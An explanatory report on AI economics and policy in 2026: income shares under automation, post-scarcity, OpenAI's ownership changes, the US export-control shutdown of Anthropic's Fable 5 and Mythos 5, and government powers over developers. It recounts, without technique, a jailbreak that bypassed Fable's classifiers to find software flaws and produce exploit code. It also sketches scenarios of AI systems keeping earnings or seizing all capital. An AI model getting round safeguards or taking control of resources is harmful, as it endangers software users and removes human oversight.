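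| Scenario | Physical capital's eventual share | Human work's eventual share | AI software's eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Stable, below 100% | The rest | Falls to zero after an early rise |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | Stable, below 100% | The rest | Falls to zero, perhaps after a longer rise |
| AI does all essential tasks | Rises to 100% | Falls to zero | May soar at first, then falls to zero |

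Under partial automation, workers move into the tasks that AI cannot do. AI becomes so plentiful that these human tasks limit production, and a growing share of spending goes to them because of Baumol's cost disease. Inequality rises for a while and then returns towards its earlier level. Under full automation, human work is no longer essential and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. Income then becomes as unequal as the ownership of capital. If foreigners own a country's machines, much of the income would also go abroad.

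Growiec and colleagues consider two further scenarios in which AI systems receive income. In one, autonomous systems keep their earnings and buy capital, while respecting human property. The economy grows faster, but the share of it that humans own shrinks toward zero. In the other, AI seizes all physical capital and decides how much, if anything, people receive.

AI software's share eventually falls to zero in all three scenarios in the table. Developers can copy software onto every available chip, so only the chips are scarce. This result is the most direct theoretical challenge to the idea that developers will keep the gains. But the model does not specify monopoly power and assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A developer that kept its best model to itself could charge more than that. The model also has no timetable, so the period in which AI software's share rises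 sharply could last two years or twenty.

The model's categories are kinds of asset, and a company can own more than one. Google trains leading models and also designs chips and owns data centres, so it would keep earning if income moved from software to hardware. Anthropic rents most of its compute. If Growiec and colleagues are right, a developer in Anthropic's position would have to use its early profits to buy physical capital before those profits disappeared.

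## Would wealth still matter in a post-scarcity economy?

People who argue over who will keep the income from AI assume that it will be worth having. If AI made nearly everything plentiful, a developer might capture all of that income and find that it bought little that other people did not already have. How likely this is depends on what "post-scarcity" means, and people use the term for three different conditions.

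### Three meanings of post-scarcity

In its most modest sense, post-scarcity means that everyone has enough food, shelter, medicine and schooling. The world can already afford this. It produces roughly $14,500 per person per year, while the World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. About 800 million people still live below that line.

In debates about AI, "post-scarcity" usually means that most goods cost so little that nearly everyone can have plenty of them. Nothing in economics rules this out, and it has already happened to some goods, such as copies of songs. But cheap cognitive work would not be enough, because most products also need energy, materials and land. Machines would also have to build other machines, and energy would have to become very cheap.

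Post-scarcity in the most ambitious sense would mean no binding limits at all, which physics rules out. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. Energy use would reach that level in about 300 years if it grew by 3 per cent a year, and in about 35 years at 30 per cent. Moving into space would postpone the limit, but at 30 per cent a year people would need the Sun's entire output in less than 120 years. Time and particular locations, such as a house by the sea, would also stay scarce however much energy people had. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) expects land, minerals, energy, computing infrastructure, human attention and trusted institutions to stay scarce after AGI.

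### What Keynes got right

The idea that growth could make money unimportant is much older than AI. As the Great Depression set in, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. That required growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He assumed no important wars or increase in population.

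Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only because satisfying such needs puts them above others. He thought growth might soon satisfy the absolute needs. People would then work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mainly to avoid restlessness, and would come to see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity."

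According to Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, rich countries had met Keynes's growth prediction by 2023, despite a world war. His prediction about leisure has so far been wrong. HumanProgress' *Working hours in wealthy countries declined by half over last 150 years* puts the average work week in those countries at 25 to 35 hours, counting holidays. Bibow sees only glimpses of the change in morals that Keynes predicted.

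Keynes's fifteen-hour week may still be a long way off. Using data since 1800, Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* that working hours fall by about 0.15 per cent when productivity rises by 1 per cent. If that relationship held, cutting the week from 30 hours to 15 would take a hundredfold rise in productivity. They warn against applying the figure mechanically, because most of the decline came between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties fought for it. AI could end paid work much sooner by eliminating jobs, but Keynes assumed that people would have enough money to enjoy their leisure.

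Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that Keynes was wrong because he did not foresee the well-off taking most of the productivity gains since the 1980s. Keynes himself suggested another explanation when he conceded that the need to be better off than others might be insatiable, since the general standard of living rises as everyone tries to get above it.

### Goods that nobody can make more of

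The economist Fred Hirsch built a theory on this concession in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, in which he called some goods positional. Donald Hirsch, in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, quotes the definition, which covers things that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and things that get worse as more people use them. The reference entry *Positional economy* gives the examples of top jobs and front seats at the opera. Not everyone can have a front seat, even if a more productive economy builds more opera houses.

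If a lake has ten houses and a hundred families would each pay up to a fifth of their income to rent one, the ten richest families get the houses, at a rent just above what the eleventh richest would pay. If the eleventh richest family earns $100,000 a year, the rent is about $20,000. If AI multiplies every family's income by ten, the same ten families live by the lake and pay about $200,000. If one of those families' incomes had not risen, it would probably have to leave, however cheap food and furniture had become.

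In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of *Social Limits to Growth*, Hirsch concluded that extra output does less and less to satisfy people as positional motives become more important. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejected what he took to be the book's central claim, that growth merely pushes up the prices of positional goods. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) accepts that the supply of some goods is fixed but calls Hirsch needlessly gloomy. The critics are right about many goods, such as vaccines, which work just as well when the neighbours have had them too. The ninety families who never lived by the lake are also still ten times richer.

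A shortage of status need not be as fixed as a shortage of lakefront land, because people can invent new things to be best at. This is less reassuring when the positional good is political influence, because those who have it can change the rules for everyone else. If two donors want opposite things from the same minister, the richer one has an advantage, however cheap basic goods become.

### Falling prices and flat incomes

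Cheaper goods can make people much better off without raising anyone's pay. Suppose a household spends its whole income of $40,000 a year, $36,000 of it on goods that AI can make cheaper and $4,000 on land. If the price of those goods falls by 90 per cent and the price of land stays the same, the household can buy everything it used to buy for $7,600 and have $32,400 left over.

Investors could be disappointed in the same economy. As in Graylin's bakery example, a company that sells ten times as much at a tenth of the price earns no extra revenue, so anyone who bought its shares expecting tenfold revenue has overpaid. Lower prices let shareholders buy more with their dividends, but they could have had the same benefit by keeping their savings in cash.

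Falling prices are a greater risk for borrowers, because their debts don't shrink along with prices. Anthropic has $895 billion of spending commitments, and any of those contracts that fix the price in dollars would become harder to pay if the price of tokens fell faster than the number sold grew. A family with a mortgage would have the same problem if its wages fell along with prices.

Central banks usually aim for prices to rise by about 2 per cent a year, and they would probably create money to prevent a general fall in prices. Wages and land prices might then rise in dollars while the price of AI-made goods held steady. Households would gain about as much as if prices had fallen, since what they can buy depends on prices relative to incomes.

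### What would the winners do with the money?

NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reports that OpenAI warned its investors that the role of money after AGI may be hard to predict. The company also advised them to think of an investment as something like a donation. SoftBank still led a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Companies warn of remote risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what OpenAI's managers expected.

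Money would probably survive, because people would still need a way to settle who gets a lake house or an hour of a data centre's time, and prices are a convenient one. It is more plausible that extra money would lose most of its usefulness. If an investor lives on $50,000 a year, OpenAI shares that bring in another $50,000 at today's prices double her spending. If AI has become so productive that everyone already lives as people with $5 million a year do now, the same shares add 1 per cent.

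*$1 billion is not enough* applies similar reasoning to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. It argues that the Foundation should spend tens of billions of dollars a year now, because its gifts will do less good once superintelligent AI is eliminating poverty. The Foundation might have far more to give if it waited, so the argument works only if the new wealth reaches poor people without the Foundation's help.

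OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, it announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and that later investors would probably have lower limits (OpenAI, 2019). Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, this surplus would be orders of magnitude larger than what it owed to investors and staff.

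OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. All shareholders now own the same ordinary kind of stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At the time of the change, the Foundation held 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork for a possible public share sale, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

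Suppose, for simplicity, that the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid its owners $500 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, but its 26 per cent stake would give it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but its stake would give it only $2.6 trillion. The nonprofit also has a warrant, a right to further shares, which would make up some of that shortfall if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

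*Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes a letter in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, justified removing the cap. He wrote that it had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many great AGI companies. If he is right, OpenAI will never earn enough for the cap to have mattered much, but if he is wrong, removing it moved trillions of dollars from a charity to shareholders.

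### Property needs someone to enforce it

A share certificate or a bank balance is valuable because other people honour it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which Russia still legally owned but could not spend.

The decline of Europe's aristocrats, who lived off their land, is a reason to doubt that humans could live off their capital indefinitely if AI did nearly all the work, as some people assume they will. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, but within two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries peacefully. The highest returns came from factories and railways, which landowners understood less well than farms. Many new firms grew by reinvesting their own profits, so outsiders had few chances to invest. Landowners also found it hard to set rents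 that captured all the gains, because they could not tell how much a factory would earn on a given site.

If newcomers keep getting even part of the new wealth, they eventually hold most of the total. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, newcomers get half of the new wealth and the existing owners divide the rest in proportion to what they have. After ten doublings, the original owners are 58 times as rich as they were at the start but hold less than 6 per cent of the total. If newcomers got only a tenth of the new wealth, the original owners' share would still fall to about 60 per cent.

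In an AI economy, the newcomers might be AI systems that kept and invested their earnings, as in one scenario from Growiec and colleagues. Humans could lose control even if they owned everything. Shareholders already find it hard to supervise managers, and it would be harder if the managers were AI systems that worked much too fast for shareholders to follow.

The comparison with the aristocracy has weaknesses. The industrialists who displaced landowners could own property and run for office, whereas AI systems can do neither, and their earnings belong to a person or a company. Governments could keep the law that way, and companies have little reason to build systems that refuse to hand over what they earn. An ordinary investor can also buy a fund with shares in thousands of companies, though it will leave out most start-ups. And a group can lose its dominance without becoming poor. The Grosvenor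 family still owns much of Mayfair in central London, which industrial growth made far more valuable than it had been as farmland.

Most of these replies assume that governments will go on enforcing human ownership. So far, rulers have needed many people's help to do anything on a large scale. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders to confiscate property, and a government that depends on taxing workers has a reason to keep them productive. If machines did the policing, the fighting and most of the work, those restraints would weaken. Whoever directed the machines could decide which property claims to honour. A large bank balance would then offer little protection, and it would not buy electricity or chips if their owners refused to sell or the government stopped them from selling.

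The people who run AI companies seem to care about control as well as income. For its share sale, Anthropic planned a special share that would give its founders a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters but no economic rights (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The prospectus warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also lists as a threat to the business the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One federal court largely sided with the company in August 2026, but another upheld the designation in September.

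Money remains useful in the meantime. While courts function and sellers accept payment, a rich developer can buy power stations, land and political influence. An owner who expected money to stop mattering would have good reason to buy these things early.

### Would abundance reach people without an income?

Keynes named four things that would determine how soon people reached "economic bliss": control of population, the avoidance of war, trust in science and the rate of saving. He could leave out who would own the machines because most people in 1930 earned wages, and wages had tended to rise with productivity. Ruan points out that if AI does most of the work, wages stop being a reliable way to distribute claims on what the economy produces.

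Someone with no money cannot buy even a 40-cent loaf of bread. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had more food in 1943, when a famine killed perhaps three million people, than in 1941, when there was no famine. Rural labourers starved because food prices had risen far beyond their wages. Historians dispute his harvest figures, but people can go hungry beside full warehouses if they have nothing to exchange for the food.

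Economists call an allocation efficient if nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. An economy in which one person owns all the robots and everyone else starves can be efficient by this definition, because feeding the others would make the owner worse off. According to the second welfare theorem, a standard result in economics, markets can under certain conditions reach any efficient allocation, including a much more equal one, if someone first redistributes what people own. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that this may no longer hold after AGI, for instance because AI systems could manipulate the preferences that markets are supposed to satisfy.

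Companies give some things away, such as the free version of ChatGPT, and advertising can cover some of the cost. But advertisers pay to reach people who can buy things, so they would have little reason to pay to reach a population without income. Housing is harder to give away than software because it takes up land that richer people may also want, or that may be needed for machines.

Abundance would at least make generosity cheaper. Giving every person on Earth $1,500 a year would take about a tenth of world output today, and about a hundredth if output grew tenfold. Whether anyone would pay is a political matter. Governments have not given each of the 800 million people in extreme poverty another $3 a day, although it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

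## What happened when the US government cut off access to two AI models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone that night. Most customers waited more than two weeks to get them back. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

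### Three days on sale

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend their systems. Fable 5 went on general sale. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check its users' requests and block any that might help a cyberattack.

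On Thursday evening, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, told officials that its researchers had jailbroken the new model, bypassing its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic left them running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

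David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account in a post described in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was, but both say the government asked first and Anthropic declined. Anthropic complied only after receiving a legal order, which carried a threat of criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

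### Why a nationality rule shut out Americans

The order applied to foreign nationals abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but exempted permanent residents. Websites can usually estimate a user's location, and Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries from its best models. But location does not reveal citizenship, since a Canadian engineer in San Francisco may share an office network and a company account with American colleagues.

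To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check users' passports or immigration papers, and it had no reliable way to do this in real time. If 100 million users were foreign nationals, even a check that caught 99.9 per cent of them would have left 100,000 with access.

A future order like this might be less disruptive for Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their business customers to consider whether they need ways to determine users' nationality. If they build such systems, the government could exclude foreigners without the political damage of cutting off its own citizens.

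### The legal tools

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department often does this by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can act much faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the department has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

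S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the Anthropic letter had not needed review by other departments. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a firm in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer on its staff, it needs the same licence it would need to send them to China.

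Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Four House members, two from each party, asked in Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the consultation process that the first provision requires and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk.

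### Does using a model export it?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, so their weights did not move when foreigners used them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

| Possible export | Why it might count | Why it might not justify the order |
|---|---|---|
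| The weights | They are the technology itself | Ordinary users never receive them, so a control would affect only some of Anthropic's foreign staff |
| The model's answers | Some could contain information needed to make or use a controlled item | Most do not, and the order covered all use of the models |
| Use of the running model | Foreigners could benefit from dangerous abilities without having the weights | The department has long treated remote use of software as a service |

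Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that it covered remote use. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Congress would have little reason to grant this power if the department already had it. Mayer Brown's lawyers point to three official opinions that were still on the department's website. In these opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

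Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* puts more weight on the order's breadth and secrecy than Rozenshtein's article, published the same day. Earlier "is informed" letters usually concerned sales to particular buyers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world. It also singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, so some people suspected a political motive.

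Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, a day after both articles appeared, and its text made the government's position look weaker. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a post on the Harvard Law Review's blog, identifies the word "release" as the central difficulty. A deemed export requires a release of technology, and under the department's own 2016 rule, potential access alone does not count as a release. The post also questions using a provision about military intelligence in a few countries to exclude everyone who is not American.

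The government's best reply is probably that users could distill a model, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. The Harvard post compares distillation to working out a program's source code, which people write, from its object code, which computers run. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be more practical than reconstructing source code. But distillation takes a huge number of requests, which would justify limits on heavy users more easily than a ban on a Canadian who wants help with a contract.

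Loveless makes a broader case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason for Congress to extend the law to hosted models, but a weaker reason to think the existing rules already cover them.

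No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its programmers included Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court to set the order aside. The Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so Legion might have struggled even with a good argument about what counts as an export. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

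### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Sacks described this as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as narrow and the flaws as minor. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

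Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call."

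A government might reasonably treat a small bypass as a warning of a larger one, and this was a better argument for cutting off access than the flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities and give anyone who used it on Fable something close to Mythos. But the same reasoning would have justified keeping Fable off the market indefinitely, and the government let it return after Anthropic blocked the particular technique Amazon had found.

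Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another worry, that China might have gained access to Mythos. Such a worry would explain why officials chose export controls, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic denied that the government had ever raised the issue.

The government and Anthropic were partly arguing about different questions. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes control based on added risk from control based on capability. Added risk depends on what a model lets an attacker do that other available tools do not. If control is based on capability, a dangerous ability is enough to justify it, even if other models have the same ability. Anthropic argued in its defence that Fable had added nothing in Amazon's tests. An administration official told Axios that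 other companies' models were not a threat because none had reached Mythos's level, which is a claim about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed.

Control based on capability is easier to administer because officials don't have to track every rival model. It also lets them act before a dangerous ability spreads irreversibly. But it could eventually cover nearly every leading model, and withdrawing a model can also harm security. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to both models while testing them. A group of cybersecurity executives warned that the order could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

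### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

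Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It also promised to assign staff to the government's research priorities and supply compute for official testing. DW reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls referred to Anthropic's commitments to address security risks and cooperate with the government.

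These promises resemble a scheme that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown. Under the order, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to an advanced model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence for new models but does not mention export controls. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in August the White House decided to share the scheme's details only with selected companies.

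Participation is voluntary, but developers now know that the government could restrict their models if they decline. Kessler told Congress that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if companies did not follow the order's procedure. On the day access to Mythos was partly restored, another developer announced that it would first release its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, although it had received no public order. One person familiar with the Anthropic case described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime."

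Anthropic does not object to licensing in principle. Shortly before the shutdown, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic had to obey a private letter about disputed facts that provided no such standards or process.

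### What the government gained

The Commerce Department stopped sales of a hosted model in less than five hours. It could do this because every request went through systems Anthropic controlled, and Anthropic's managers were subject to American law. If Anthropic had published the weights, the department could not have recalled the copies by sending a letter.

The order specified whom Anthropic had to exclude, but it did not require the company to hand over the model's weights or code, or to provide the staff who knew how to run it. So the government could not have offered Fable to customers itself or built a successor.

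The government did not take any of Anthropic's income either. The shutdown fell entirely in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic still made an operating profit. That is weak evidence about the effects of a longer ban, because the company lost its newest models for only the last 18 days of the quarter and kept selling the others. An export ban could be very expensive for a developer and still earn the state nothing. Anthropic promised compute and staff time afterwards, but for testing and research on security.

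### When a developer chooses its own customers

Anthropic had itself already used a similar power to restrict access. In April 2026 it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Restricted releases like this are meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. A developer needs no statute to do this, because it can refuse to open accounts for anyone else.

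Whether Anthropic or Lutnick wrote the list may make little difference to a hospital that is not on it. The hospital may even have more recourse against the government, since it can sue officials or ask members of Congress to question them. But a developer can exclude customers only from its own models, and they can go to a competitor, whereas the government could send the same letter to every American developer.

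Anthropic and government officials also have different reasons to widen access. Anthropic makes money from additional customers, and it began selling a version to the general public within about two months. An official earns nothing by approving another user and may take the blame if that user attacks someone. But a developer can be biased towards companies it depends on, such as its cloud providers. Anthropic's cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all Glasswing partners.

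Even before June, Anthropic was not entirely free to choose its customers. The Next Web reports that the administration had opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while the National Security Agency kept using it. When Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls were gone, it was still coordinating with the government on when its other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign, could have Mythos 5.

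## Could a government take over AI developers, and could they resist?

The export-control order of June 2026 stopped Anthropic from selling two models, but it gave officials no say in how the models behaved or what the company built next. The US government has other powers that could give it a greater say. The table lists them from lightest to heaviest.

| Instrument | What the government could get | What it would still lack |
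|---|---|---|
| Procurement pressure | Terms that suit its own agencies | Any say over other customers |
| Licensing or emergency shutdown | A veto over releasing or running a model | The ability to use or improve the model |
| Defense Production Act | First call on a developer's products | Ownership, and probably new kinds of product |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | A way to keep a developer out of military work | That developer's products |
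| Merged national project | Direction of research across companies | Rival developers to turn to |
| Nationalisation | Ownership, profits and the weights | Any guarantee that the staff will stay |

### Contracts, licences and shutdown orders

A government that buys AI can demand contract terms from developers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Agencies have wide freedom to choose suppliers, though the Constitution forbids them to punish a company for its opinions. Pressure through contracts is weak against a developer with many other customers. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year is about 0.15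 per cent of the company's annual sales at their third-quarter rate.

No federal law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. If the president proclaimed a threat of war, the Communications Act of 1934 would let him close or take over facilities for "wire communication", with compensation for the owners. No president has applied this power to an AI developer, and a court might decide that a data centre is not such a facility.

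*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2026 he asked state agencies for recommendations on kill switches and on auditors who would work inside the companies. In November the state released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at the labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On 7 December lawmakers introduced bills that would ensure developers have emergency shutdown plans and put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*).

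A law that only requires a shutdown plan gives officials less power than a law that lets them order a shutdown, because the developer still decides when to use the plan. Either law could be slow to take effect. Moses notes that California's laws usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two thirds of legislators vote for an earlier start. The US Justice Department also has a task force that targets the state's AI laws.

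Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version of her FRONTIER Act in November. Hashim and colleagues report that it sets a federal floor for AI legislation and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. A floor normally leaves states free to set stricter rules. One draft of the bill would have overridden state law on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would probably still have allowed a Californian shutdown law.

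### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them before other customers' orders. President Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order that made AI developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

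The government has to pay for what it orders. Under the Act's regulations, a company may refuse an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. If the Pentagon ordered Claude without any restrictions on its use, Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were among its regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to refuse less would be a new product. The second argument would be weak if the restrictions existed only in the contract, because the product would not have to change. No court has decided the question. The Act also let the president requisition property until 1953, when Congress let that power lapse.

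Companies might sometimes welcome the Act. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Baker (2025) responded with *Anthropic's Settlement Shows the U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits*. He urged Trump to invoke the Act to resolve what he saw as a crisis for American AI companies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on the model's use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated how AI could be used for surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon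 switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, one for each law.

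Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all of its claims. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had no power to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company. Her evidence included an email to Amodei, sent the day after the designation, in which the official who made the case against Anthropic wrote that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers and rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

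The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

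The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law, passed in 2018. The majority read it to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it had no kill switch, and Lin had accepted undisputed evidence that the company cannot alter Claude or turn it off once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

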